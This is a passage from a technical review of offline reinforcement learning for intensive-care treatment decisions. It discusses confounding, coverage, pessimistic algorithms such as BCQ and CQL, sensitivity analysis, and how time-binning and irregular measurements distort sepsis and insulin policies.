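This has to hold at every decision. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, regard it as almost always false when nobody knows exactly how the decisions were made. Clinicians act on what they see and on conversations with patients, and little of that is recorded in the database. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics.

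The third is the Markov assumption, that the state holds the relevant history:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Two patients may both have a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, one without any drugs and the other after twelve hours of rising norepinephrine doses. A state that contains only the pressure is identical for both patients.

The assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because adding variables to the state makes hidden confounding less likely but also splits the patients into smaller groups, in which some treatments may never have been given. In the invented example, recording severity removes the confounding but leaves only 100 untreated severe patients to learn from.

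Researchers often do not mention these assumptions. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 studies of treatments that change over time, 20 of which used reinforcement learning. Of the 60 studies, 68% did not mention positivity and 35% did not mention the need to measure all confounders. Only six mentioned both of these and consistency, the assumption that a treatment has the same effect however the patient came to receive it.

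The review also covers a problem specific to repeated decisions. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure, and the new pressure influences the next dose. An analysis that adjusts only for the patient's condition on arrival leaves out the reason for later doses, while an ordinary regression that holds later pressure constant removes part of the drug's benefit from the estimate. Working backwards through the decisions, as Q-learning does, avoids both errors if the three assumptions hold. Smit and colleagues found 16 studies that reported estimates with and without adjustment for these later changes, and the two estimates often differed substantially.

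### Full and partial coverage

Many statistical methods assume full coverage, meaning that every action has some chance of occurring after every possible history. With 25 actions, there are 15,625 possible sequences of three decisions and about $10^{25}$ sequences of 18, more than any hospital will ever record.

A weaker condition is enough for some algorithms. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be a good policy, $d(s,a)$ the share of its decisions that would involve action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho(s,a)$ the corresponding share in the records. Partial coverage requires only that

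$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)} < \infty$$

If a state-action pair makes up 10% of the good policy's decisions but 0.1% of the records, $C$ is at least 100. Treatments that the good policy never uses don't affect $C$, so the records don't need to include absurd doses.

Nobody can check the condition, because nobody knows the good policy in advance. A policy of few interventions may be excellent and still fail the condition if doctors have hardly ever treated patients that way. A program can then do no better than the best policy that the records cover.

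Even when positivity holds at each decision, whole courses of treatment can also be extremely rare. If doctors withhold a drug from half of all similar patients at each decision, only one patient in 262,144 goes without it 18 times in a row. Namkoong and colleagues found in simulations that insufficient overlap between the old and new policies became a problem beyond ten steps.

### Why Q-learning overrates rare treatments

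Suppose a common treatment has a true survival rate of 80%, and five rare ones, each given to four patients in this state, have a true rate of 70%. The chance that all four patients on a given rare treatment survive is $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$, so the chance that this happens for at least one of the five is about 75%. That treatment has an estimated survival rate of 100%, and Q-learning selects it. The Bellman equation passes the inflated value back to earlier states, which also raises the estimated values of treatments that lead to this state.

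A neural network can give a high value to a treatment that never appears in the records, because it extrapolates from other treatments and other patients. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. The estimates can be too high or too low, but choosing the treatment with the highest estimate tends to favour those that are too high. A program that can act in the world corrects such an estimate by trying the treatment and seeing the poor result, which a program limited to fixed records cannot do.

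The experiments used a simulated one-legged robot. One program learned to control it by trial and error. A second used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but chose none of the actions, and it did worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the second program soon selected actions that the expert didn't take, and its value estimates grew without limit.

### Restricting and penalising rare actions

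Fujimoto, Meger and Precup responded with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions resembling those in the records. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to separate actions, such as the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations. A model first estimates the behaviour policy, $\hat\pi_b$. The allowed actions in state $s$ are

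$$B(s) = \left\{ a : \frac{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \hat\pi_b(a' \mid s)} > \tau \right\}$$

and the Bellman equation takes its maximum over these alone:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r + \gamma \max_{a' \in B(s')} Q(s',a') \right]$$

If doctors choose four doses with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, a threshold of $\tau = 0.3$ keeps the first two. With $\tau = 0$ the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it imitates the doctors' most common choice. In tests on Atari games with ten million recorded moves, most algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced the data, but BCQ matched or beat it.

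BCQ is guaranteed to do at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state, but only in a simple version of the method and only when each action has one certain result, which is never true of a patient. The threshold also depends on proportions rather than the number of patients, so in a state with three patients, a dose that one of them received would pass.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of rare actions instead of banning them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual error in the Bellman equation:

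$$\min_Q \; \kappa\left( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim D}[Q(s,a)] \right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the data, $y$ is the Bellman target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state), $\mu$ is a distribution that favours actions with high Q-values, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes down the values of actions that $\mu$ favours, and the second pushes up the values of actions that doctors took. If the program stores a separate value for every state and action, each update comes to

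$$Q(s,a) = y - \kappa\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose a rare treatment, given to 10% of patients, has an estimated survival of 0.90, and a common one, given to 90%, has 0.85. With $\kappa = 0.02$ and $\mu$ split equally between them, the estimate for the rare treatment drops to 0.82 and the estimate for the common one rises to 0.859, so the policy now selects the common one.

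Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\kappa$, the estimated value of the policy is very likely no higher than its true value. They also prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the behaviour policy. The limit tightens as the number of records grows, but it contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for the usual $\gamma = 0.99$, so it offers little reassurance about a particular ward.

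The lower bound applies to the policy's average value and not to the value of each action, as the increase for the common treatment shows. Treating less depends on comparing the values of single actions within a slack $\delta$, and CQL deliberately widens the gaps between common and rare actions. A difference of 0.02 between two CQL values therefore no longer means two percentage points of survival.

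*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) compared CQL with an ordinary deep Q-learning method on records of diabetes and sepsis. CQL's recommendations were closer to clinical practice and had better estimated outcomes. But where doctors use one treatment most of the time, CQL tends to recommend it even when a rarer one is better. The researchers therefore resampled the records so that rare treatments appeared more often, which improved the estimated outcomes further. But resampling repeats the same patients' records, so it weakens the penalty without adding evidence.

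A third approach is to learn a model of how patients respond to treatment and to penalise actions where the model is uncertain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, fit a model that predicts the next state from the patient's whole history, not just from the current state. For each history $h$ and action $a$ they calculate $u(h,a)$, a limit on how far the model's prediction is likely to be from the truth. The policy then maximises a reduced reward,

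$$\tilde r(h,a) = \hat r(h,a) - \kappa\, u(h,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward that the model predicts and $\kappa$ again sets the degree of pessimism. With high probability, the final policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V(\pi^\dagger) - V(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}\left[u_k(h_k,a_k)\right] + \text{training error}$$

for $K$ decisions and constants $b_k$. The expectation follows the good policy $\pi^\dagger$, so uncertainty about other treatments doesn't enter the bound. This is where partial coverage does its work.

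If the next state depends linearly on known features of the history, the part of the loss bound that comes from limited data scales roughly as $K^2/\sqrt{n}$ for $K$ decisions and $n$ patients, and no method can do much better in the worst case. Halving this part takes four times as many patients. Keeping it the same while going from three decisions to the AI Clinician's 18 takes $6^4 = 1{,}296$ times as many. The formula omits the coverage ratio, which it treats as a constant, although the ratio may be enormous.

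In simulations with three decisions, the penalty helped most when doctors chose the best action 95% of the time, because the data then contained few examples of other actions. When they chose it only 55% of the time, a small penalty or none worked best. The team then used the first three decisions for 16,265 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with organ failure as the outcome. A moderate penalty gave a higher estimated value than none, and the largest one tested did worse. At the first decision, an unpenalised method recommended vasopressor doses that the team considered dangerously high, as would be expected if it overrated rare actions.

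Newer methods are designed to give the same protection with less computation. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, penalises each recorded state and action by its average distance from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. In the sepsis test on MIMIC-III, the policy agreed with clinicians in 64% of decisions overall, compared with 69% without the penalty, and in 86% of decisions near the end of a stay, compared with 75%. The policy's advantage over the clinicians is measured by its own Q-values, so the test doesn't show whether patients would do better.

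### Uncertainty as a reason to treat

When data are scarce, a pessimistic algorithm can favor treatment where a sparing policy would withhold it. The stringent dialysis strategy withheld treatment in uncertain cases, but a pessimistic algorithm lowers the estimated value of actions doctors rarely took. For very sick patients, the rare action is usually withholding treatment, so pessimism can favor treating them.

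A small hospital might have records of 100 severe patients from the earlier example. Of the 90 who were treated, 60% survived, and of the 10 who were not, 40% survived. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of treatment runs from −12 to 52 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the next patient would go untreated under a stringent rule. She would be treated under a pessimistic rule that subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, which gives treatment a value of 0.50 and no treatment 0.09.

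The pessimistic rule is clearly better for severe patients, but it would keep recommending treatment for mild patients whom doctors usually treat out of habit. A sensible design would apply pessimism first, then look for the least invasive action only among those with enough evidence, although this would leave some unnecessary treatment in place.

### Does staying close to practice limit the damage?

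Pessimistic algorithms address scarce data, not confounding. Without severity, the records in the invented example still contain 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients. BCQ allows both actions, CQL has no rare action to penalize, and the statistical uncertainty is only about one or two percentage points. With a mild penalty, all three approaches would treat nobody.

A natural reply is that a policy close enough to practice can't do much harm, because the doctors' choices already reflect what they saw at the bedside. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, offer the simplest policy of this kind. A decision tree sorts patients into groups that doctors treat alike, and the policy recommends the $k$ commonest treatments in each group. It keeps their relative frequencies:

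$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \text{Top-}k(s)} \hat\pi_b(a' \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in \text{Top-}k(s)$$

and gives every other treatment a probability of zero. With $k = 1$, everyone in a group gets the commonest treatment. A second version picks whichever of the $k$ commonest treatments had the best average outcome in the group.

Matsson and colleagues tested both versions on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100. Current practice averaged 71.6. The most common treatment had an estimated value of 74.1, and choosing among the three most common by outcome raised this to 85.3. The estimates were 83.0 for BCQ and 67.3 for CQL, but a policy that chose treatments at random got 97.9, because its estimate depended on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The high estimates are therefore weak evidence that a policy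 is better than current practice. The researchers also warn that hidden confounding may inflate the estimate for the version that uses outcomes.

The reply can be tested directly on the invented patients, since their true outcomes are known. The test again assumes that the records give the correct severity for 90% of patients.

| Policy | Patients treated | True mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 1,000 | 23.45% |
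| Commonest treatment in each recorded category | 1,000 | 23.45% |
| Better recorded outcome of the two treatments | 0 | 32.5% |

Following the most common treatment is safe here and matches the doctors' results, although it treats some different patients. Choosing the treatment with the better recorded outcomes does far worse, even though doctors gave both options to at least 18% of patients in each category. BCQ's result depends on $\tau$: with $\tau = 0.3$ it allows only the most common treatment, while with $\tau = 0.1$ it allows both and treats nobody.

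Staying close to the doctors' recorded choices offers less protection when the records omit severity altogether. Doctors then seem to treat half of all patients at random, and a policy that copies them by tossing a coin has a mortality of 27.25%. It matches the recorded treatment frequencies exactly but does worse than the doctors, because they knew whom to treat. Such an even split also looks like a decision point.

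So the reply is partly right, because staying close to practice prevents the worst errors if the records capture most of what doctors respond to and outcomes have little influence on the choice between common treatments. But the policy in the table that picks the most common treatment doesn't reduce treatment at all. The more a policy uses recorded outcomes to justify fewer interventions, the less protection it gets from staying close to practice.

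### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a result. Namkoong and colleagues limit the influence of a hidden factor $u$ by a number $\Gamma \ge 1$. For any two treatments $a$ and $a'$ and any two values $u$ and $u'$ of the factor,

$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h,u)}{\pi_b(a \mid h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h,u')} \le \Gamma$$

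With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. With $\Gamma = 2$, the factor can at most double the odds that a patient gets one treatment rather than the other.

Suppose that doctors make a single decision for each patient, whether to treat, and that they treat half of a group. If 80% of the treated patients survive, their odds of survival are 4 to 1. With $\Gamma = 2$, the untreated half's odds under treatment could have been as low as 2 to 1, or 67% survival. Treating everybody would then give at least 73% survival. A cruder method, which divides the 80% estimate by $\Gamma$, gives a lower bound of 40% and would rule out almost any policy.

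Small biases multiply over many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. Half the patients have a good prognosis, which the records don't show. Suppose $\Gamma$ is 2, and doctors leave patients with a good prognosis untreated 59% of the time and the rest 41% of the time. Among patients left untreated at all 18 decisions, those with a good outcome outnumber the others by $2^{18/2} = 512$ to 1. More data would not correct this bias. It is a particular danger for policies that treat sparingly, because their best evidence comes from patients whom doctors repeatedly left untreated.

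Useful bounds therefore need a stronger assumption, so the researchers assume that hidden factors affect only one decision. They tested this on a sepsis simulator in which a hidden factor influenced the first decision about antibiotics and the true $\Gamma$ was 5. Their bounds distinguished the policies with and without initial antibiotics up to $\Gamma = 5.6$, while the cruder bounds did so only up to 1.75. The assumption is plausible for a first dose of antibiotics but much less so for vasopressors, which staff adjust throughout the stay according to how the patient looks.

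The analyst also has to decide how large $\Gamma$ might be. In the example with unrecorded severity, the odds of treatment are 9 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so the true $\Gamma$ is 81. An analyst who assumed that $\Gamma$ was below about 4.9 would still wrongly conclude that treating nobody is best. The odds in the example are deliberately extreme, but a doctor's judgement that a patient is in shock could easily change the odds of giving a vasopressor more than fivefold.

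*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate the limit from a proxy in the data. In tests on the same simulator with diabetes hidden, ignoring the confounding gave inaccurate estimates, especially for diabetic patients. For those patients, the proxy came close to the true sensitivity. This comparison is possible in a simulator because its designers know which patients have diabetes.

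Proxies can also help correct the bias. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a simulated dosing problem in which the best dose depends on a hidden sensitivity to the drug. As the confounding grew stronger, standard offline learning got worse, while a method that adjusted for signals correlated with the sensitivity did not. In a hospital, such signals might include nursing notes or how often staff took a patient's measurements. How well they work depends on their accuracy. In the invented example, the recorded severity was right for 90% of patients, and adjusting for it still gave the wrong answer.

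Records can omit treatments as well as symptoms. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) presents a method that allows for unrecorded actions and applies it to 500 MIMIC-III sepsis stays with 20 decisions each. The estimated total organ-failure score, where lower is better, rose as policies gave less intravenous fluid, from 62.1 for always giving it to 65.9 for giving it only when the current score was 3 or more and 68.6 for never giving it. Requiring complete data for all 20 decisions probably excluded many patients who died or recovered early, so the ranking may not hold for everyone with sepsis.

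## Observation timing: irregular records, time bins and misaligned steps

Doctors choose whom to measure and when, as well as whom to treat. For example, a nurse notices that a patient's skin has turned mottled, and a doctor orders a lactate test. The result would not be in the database if the patient had looked well. This is called informative observation, because the timing of a measurement is evidence of how ill the patient seemed.

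### What a missing lactate test means

In an invented example, 1,000 patients are in intensive care during the same four hours. Lactate is high in 40% of the 200 who look worse than before and in 5% of the 800 who look stable. Doctors test lactate in 80% of the patients who look worse and 10% of the others.

| | Patients | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 240 | 68 (28%) |
| Not tested | 760 | 52 (7%) |
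| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |

Before the laboratory reports a result, an order for a test raises the chance of a high lactate from 12% to 28%. If there is no order, the chance falls to 7%, so a missing measurement is weak evidence that lactate is not high.

Most learning programs need a number at every step, so researchers fill the gaps, as Komorowski and colleagues did. Carrying a value forward assumes that lactate has not changed since the last test. Drawing a straight line between two tests assumes steady change, and it uses the later result, which nobody at the bedside has yet. Estimating the value from similar patients who did have the test assumes that

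$$O_t \perp x_t \mid h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the true lactate, $O_t$ shows whether somebody tested it, and $h_t$ is the recorded history. In words, tested and untested patients with the same history have the same range of lactates. That is false in the example if the history doesn't include how the patients looked. An estimate from the tested patients would give each untested one a 28% chance of a high lactate, four times the true figure.

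Carrying a normal value forward works fairly well in the doctors' own records because doctors tend to skip the test when lactate is unlikely to have risen. It becomes less accurate when a policy changes the testing. If the policy orders the same 240 tests but picks the patients at random, 12% of the untested patients have a high lactate (91 people instead of 52). If it keeps the doctors' choices but cancels half of their tests at random, 86 of the 880 untested patients have a high lactate, or about 10%. The program learned from records in which the figure was 7%, and it could not detect the change from its data.

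The danger is greatest for a policy that counts blood draws as interventions. It orders fewer tests, and the missing results can make patients look stable, so they get less treatment too. The risk is smaller when the policy only gives advice, because a doctor may still notice signs such as mottled skin and treat the patient. Researchers could partially check for this problem in existing records by deleting some test results and seeing whether the recommendations change. This would show how sensitive a policy is to gaps, but it would not reveal the lactate levels of patients who were never tested.

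### How averaging can reverse an effect

Besides filling gaps, the usual preparation sorts the measurements into time bins. The concern about binning goes back to Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*. They argue that a doctor reacts to particular values at particular times, while a bin keeps only a summary such as the average. If the doctor's choice depended on the lost details, those details confound the comparison of treatments, even though the hospital recorded them.

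For example, suppose a patient's blood pressure falls from 80 to 70 to 60, and at 60 a doctor starts a drug that brings it to 66 and holds it there. In the binned data, the average is 70 before the drug and 66 after it, so the drug seems to have lowered the pressure by 4 when it actually raised it by 6.

Schulam and Saria tested the idea on a simulated quantity that swings like a weight on a spring, with random disturbances. An action gives the weight a push. At each step there was a 20% chance that the data included the current value, and the probability $p_k$ of an action depended on the values seen so far:

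$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \bar{Y}_k$$

Here $\bar{Y}_k$ is a weighted average of the past values, and a negative $\beta_1$ makes an action more likely after low values. The researchers averaged the measurements over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps and estimated the effect of an action from these averages. When $\beta_1$ was zero, so that actions did not depend on the measurements, the estimates were correct for every window. As $\beta_1$ became more negative, the estimates from wide windows moved further from the true effect. With windows of 20 and 25 steps, the action appeared to change the weight in the opposite direction to its true effect. Both the unbinned data and a continuous-time model gave the correct effect.

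The test gave binning some advantages, because the researchers kept the exact time of every action and supplied the program with everything about the system except the effect it had to estimate. But values were included in the data at random, so the experiment isolates the damage from averaging and doesn't test informative observation. It shows that binning can reverse an effect, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

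### One patient in a four-hour bin

In real datasets, time bins usually summarise treatments as well as measurements, which creates a further problem. In an invented example, staff chart a patient's mean arterial pressure at half past every hour from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. At 2 p.m., after a reading of 54, they start norepinephrine.

| Time bin | Readings (mm Hg) | Average | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|
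| 08:00–12:00 | 68, 66, 64, 62 | 65 | None |
| 12:00–16:00 | 58, 54, 68, 72 | 63 | Started at 14:00 |
| 16:00–20:00 | 71, 70, 72, 71 | 71 | Continued |

The simplest layout takes the state and the action from the same time bin. The doctors gave norepinephrine in response to a blood pressure of 54, but this layout records it as a treatment for a pressure of 63, with a next state of 71. The 63 includes two readings that the drug had already raised, so the state that should explain the dose contains part of the dose's effect.

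Another patient might have the same fall in pressure and get no drug, with readings of 58, 54, 52 and 52, which average 54. From the two records, doctors appear to treat mild hypotension and leave severe hypotension alone. A policy in use at two o'clock would have only the readings from before treatment, which average 56. The most similar states in its training data would come from patients who went untreated or in whom the drug failed.

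The remedy is to shift the action by one bin. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, by Yingchuan Sun and Shengpu Tang, uses this corrected indexing. If bin $k$ runs from $t_k$ to $t_{k+1}$ and $o_k$ is the summary of its measurements, then

$$s_k = f(o_0,\dots,o_k), \qquad a_k = \text{treatment given between } t_{k+1} \text{ and } t_{k+2}$$

The state now ends before the action begins, so it can't include the action's effects. Tang and colleagues' *Off by a beat* (2026) is about the misalignment, and *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* describes the shifted layout as the recommended approach.

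However, the shift makes the reason for treatment appear to come after it. In the example, the state before the drug becomes the morning's average of 65, and the state after it becomes the average of 63 from the bin in which the drug started. That bin includes the drop to 54 that prompted the treatment, so norepinephrine appears to lower blood pressure slightly. Bins this wide misorder events either way, because without the shift the drug's effect appears before the drug.

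### Why misaligned test data hide the error

Researchers normally test a policy on patients they held back from training. This doesn't expose a misalignment, because the held-back records have the same layout. A second invented example, in which 100 patients all start a bin with low blood pressure, illustrates this.

Suppose doctors randomly give a drug to 50 of 100 patients, so there is no confounding. By the end of the bin, pressure has recovered in 40 of the treated patients and 10 of the untreated ones. Patients whose pressure recovers have a 95% chance of survival and the others 60%, with or without the drug. Treatment therefore raises survival from 67% to 88%. Now suppose the recorded state is the pressure at the end of the bin in which the patient got the drug.

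| Recorded state | Untreated | Survival | Treated | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure still low | 40 | 60% | 10 | 60% |
| Pressure recovered | 10 | 95% | 40 | 95% |

The drug makes no difference within either row, because its whole benefit comes from moving patients from the first row to the second. A policy that prefers fewer interventions would therefore treat nobody. In held-back records with the same layout, half of the patients are in each row, so the estimated survival without treatment is the average of 60% and 95%, or 77.5%. The policy seems to match the survival rate under the doctors' decisions without using the drug, but only 67% of patients would actually survive.

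With more patients, the estimate would be more precise but still wrong. If the test records gave the pressure before treatment, all 100 patients would be in one state and the true loss would be immediately visible.

The error is worst for treatments that work quickly. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, so much of its effect occurs within the same four-hour bin and is recorded as part of the patient's state instead of being credited to the drug. An antibiotic takes far longer, so little of its effect would be misattributed this way. A sparing policy learned from misaligned data would therefore be likely to withhold the drugs that help soonest.

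### Bins of one, two, four and eight hours

Shorter bins should reduce both kinds of distortion, since less happens within each bin. Sun and Tang tested this on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, of which 5.9% ended in death. They divided the same stays into bins of one, two, four and eight hours, used the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and scaled the fluid levels to the bin length. They used a neural network to summarise each patient's history and batch-constrained Q-learning to learn the policies, with a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death.

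Policies trained on different bin widths are hard to compare, so the researchers tested every policy on records in all four widths. To test an eight-hour policy on one-hour records, they repeated its choice for eight steps. Testing a one-hour policy on eight-hour records was harder, because those records no longer contain the patient's condition at each hour. The researchers assumed that the policy's first choice stayed the same for all eight hours. Such a test can't measure the benefit of reacting quickly with short steps, which may be why all four policies had nearly the same estimates on four-hour records.

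One-hour records give the most informative comparison. The table shows results for the more stable of two versions of the method. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate.

| Bin width in training | Estimated survival (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% (93.5% to 97.9%) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3% (94.1% to 98.0%) | 47 |
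| 4 hours | 97.6% (94.0% to 99.4%) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3% (91.6% to 96.4%) | 50 |

The corresponding figure for the clinicians was 94.1%. Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and performed best overall, and discount the four-hour policy's higher estimate because it depends on so few patients. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The intervals overlap, and the test set of about 2,760 stays counted as 50 patients or fewer. In the version of the method that estimated the clinicians' behaviour with a neural network, the ranking changed from one test to the next.

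The comparison also shows that shorter bins make the policy harder to evaluate, even though they describe the patient more faithfully. A stay in one-hour bins has eight times as many decisions as the same stay in eight-hour bins, so the policy and the doctors have more chances to disagree, and fewer patients receive treatment that resembles the policy's throughout. During model selection, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour records but only about 80 with one-hour records.

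The study is also limited because it excluded stays too short to fill an eight-hour bin. The learned policies' treatment choices differed substantially from those of clinicians, which the researchers say may limit the policies' clinical use. Nobody treated a patient according to any of the policies, so the study could not show which estimates were right.

### A trial on virtual patients

A simulator can settle that question because it shows what happens when a program treats a virtual patient. Thomas Frost, Hrisheekesh Vaidya and Steve Harris used one in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, which first circulated as *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*. "Resampling" covers both binning and filling in extra time steps. They also reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 had used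 resampled data. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated unevenly spaced visits as evenly spaced, and one modelled the varying intervals.

They began with real records from 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 pairs in which a glucose reading above 10.0 mmol/L led to a higher insulin rate, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a reading below 3.9 mmol/L led to a lower rate or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. They binned the records in the shifted layout, which combines measurements from one bin with treatment from the next. If a reading and the response to it fall in the same bin, this layout reverses their order, and the high glucose seems to result from the extra insulin.

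That happened to more than 70% of the pairs, and the share rose with bin width, because the delays were short relative to the bins. If bin edges fall at random, a response 14 minutes after a reading has a $1 - 14/60 = 77\%$ chance of landing in the same one-hour bin and a 94% chance of landing in the same four-hour bin. Even one-hour bins are too wide when staff react within a quarter of an hour. Averaging also hid many of the dangerous readings. For example, glucose readings of 3.0 and 9.0 average 6.0, which looks normal. Some bins contained several dose changes, which the binned data showed as one.

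The researchers ran the trial first in a small grid world, where a player has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and then in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some animal studies. The simulator had 30 virtual patients, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children. The researchers used 18 patients for training, six for choosing between models and six for the final test. The simulation ran in ten-minute steps for up to 48 hours, and each insulin decision applied for a random period between ten minutes and two hours.

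A program that had learned by trial and error played the part of a competent but imperfect doctor and produced 10 million steps of records. Frost, Vaidya and Harris prepared these in several ways:

- with the decisions at their true times
- with every ten-minute step counted as a new decision, so that a dose held for an hour became six decisions
- in two-hour bins
- in four-hour bins

They trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each, and used the resulting policies to treat the test patients. One algorithm imitated the simulated doctor. The others were conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, which also stays close to the actions in the data. All three discounted by elapsed time, as in a semi-Markov decision process.

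With the true times, both Q-learning methods did much better than the simulated doctor. Results were worse with ten-minute decisions, worse again with two-hour bins, and worst with four-hour bins. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the doctor whose records it had learned from, and some did up to 60% worse than the same algorithm with the true times. When the imitating program learned from binned data, nearly all of its runs ended early because glucose fell below 0.6 mmol/L or rose above 33.3 mmol/L, levels that would threaten a real patient's life. The results in the grid world were very similar.

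The version with ten-minute decisions averages nothing, so averaging can't explain its failure. The researchers suggest that the program learned a policy that relies on being able to correct itself every ten minutes. If it chooses a high insulin rate for ten minutes and the rate then runs for two hours, the patient gets 12 times the intended amount. But policies trained this way also gave disappointing results when they could act every ten minutes. The researchers suggest that replacing one two-hour decision with 12 gives the program 12 chances to make a mistake and drift into situations that its data don't cover. This is another argument against frequent decisions for anyone who wants fewer interventions.

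The team also estimated each policy's performance from records alone, as researchers must do when they have no simulator, and compared the estimates with the returns the policies actually achieved. The estimates were reasonably accurate for the true times and for the ten-minute decisions, but for binned data they were 1.5 to 3 times too high. As a result, policies that at best matched the simulated doctor looked like large improvements. As in the example of the 100 patients, when test data have the same distortion as the training data, testing confirms the errors learned in training. This is worrying because 45 of the 50 reviewed studies relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

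The size of the loss may not carry over to intensive care. The simulated decisions came at random times unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The program also had only a few inputs, and Frost, Vaidya and Harris concede that this may have made it unusually sensitive to binning. Intensive care records contain dozens of variables, some of which might supply information lost by averaging. Glucose readings came every ten minutes, so the trial tested irregular decisions but not informative observation.

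### Keeping the true times

An alternative to time bins is to record each event with its own time, as Insulin4RL, Frost and Harris's dataset of insulin decisions, does. It represents the patient's state at each decision as a list of up to 400 events from the previous seven days. Each entry gives the type of event, how many minutes ago it happened and its value. For example, "Lactate, 190, 2.4" would mean a lactate of 2.4 measured 190 minutes ago. There are 140 types of event, including laboratory results, vital signs and drugs. The list ends with all infusions still running, so that those started long ago aren't left out. Nothing needs to be averaged or carried forward, and a neural network that handles sequences can learn how much weight to give an old result.

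Frost and Harris trained a network to imitate the clinicians, and it predicted the size of dose changes to within 0.61 units per hour on average. They also checked their method for estimating returns against actual outcomes in the two cases where they could, the clinicians' own decisions and the imitation of them, and the estimates agreed closely with the outcomes in both. This check is not possible for policies that depart from practice, which are the ones that matter. The data also exclude dose changes of more than 5.5 units per hour as outliers, so the most drastic corrections are missing.

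Using the true measurement times doesn't remove informative observation either. Insulin4RL has a decision at every glucose reading, and clinicians chose when to take those readings. If a nurse checks again after 15 minutes because she is worried, the network can learn to treat the short gap as a warning. That warning would be missing on a ward that checked everyone hourly.

*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) uses the gaps between measurements as an input. For each variable, the network receives the value, a marker for whether it was measured in the current step, and the time since the last measurement. If staff measure lactate at 8 am and not again until 8 pm, four-hourly records would show gaps of 4, 8 and 12 hours at the next three steps. The network also combines information across variables, so the effect of a missing lactate value can depend on whether blood pressure is steady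 or falling. From these inputs it learns a model of how patients respond to treatment, and the policy is then trained partly on patients that the model generates.

The researchers applied medDreamer to 21,233 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and 21,595 ventilated patients from eICU. To test whether its handling of gaps mattered, they replaced that part with an ordinary network and filled each gap with the nearest available value. Two estimates of the sepsis policy's value fell, from 0.27 to 0.20 and from 0.19 to 0.14. This supports the idea that gaps are informative, but the test changed the network and the filling method together, so the filling may not explain the whole drop.

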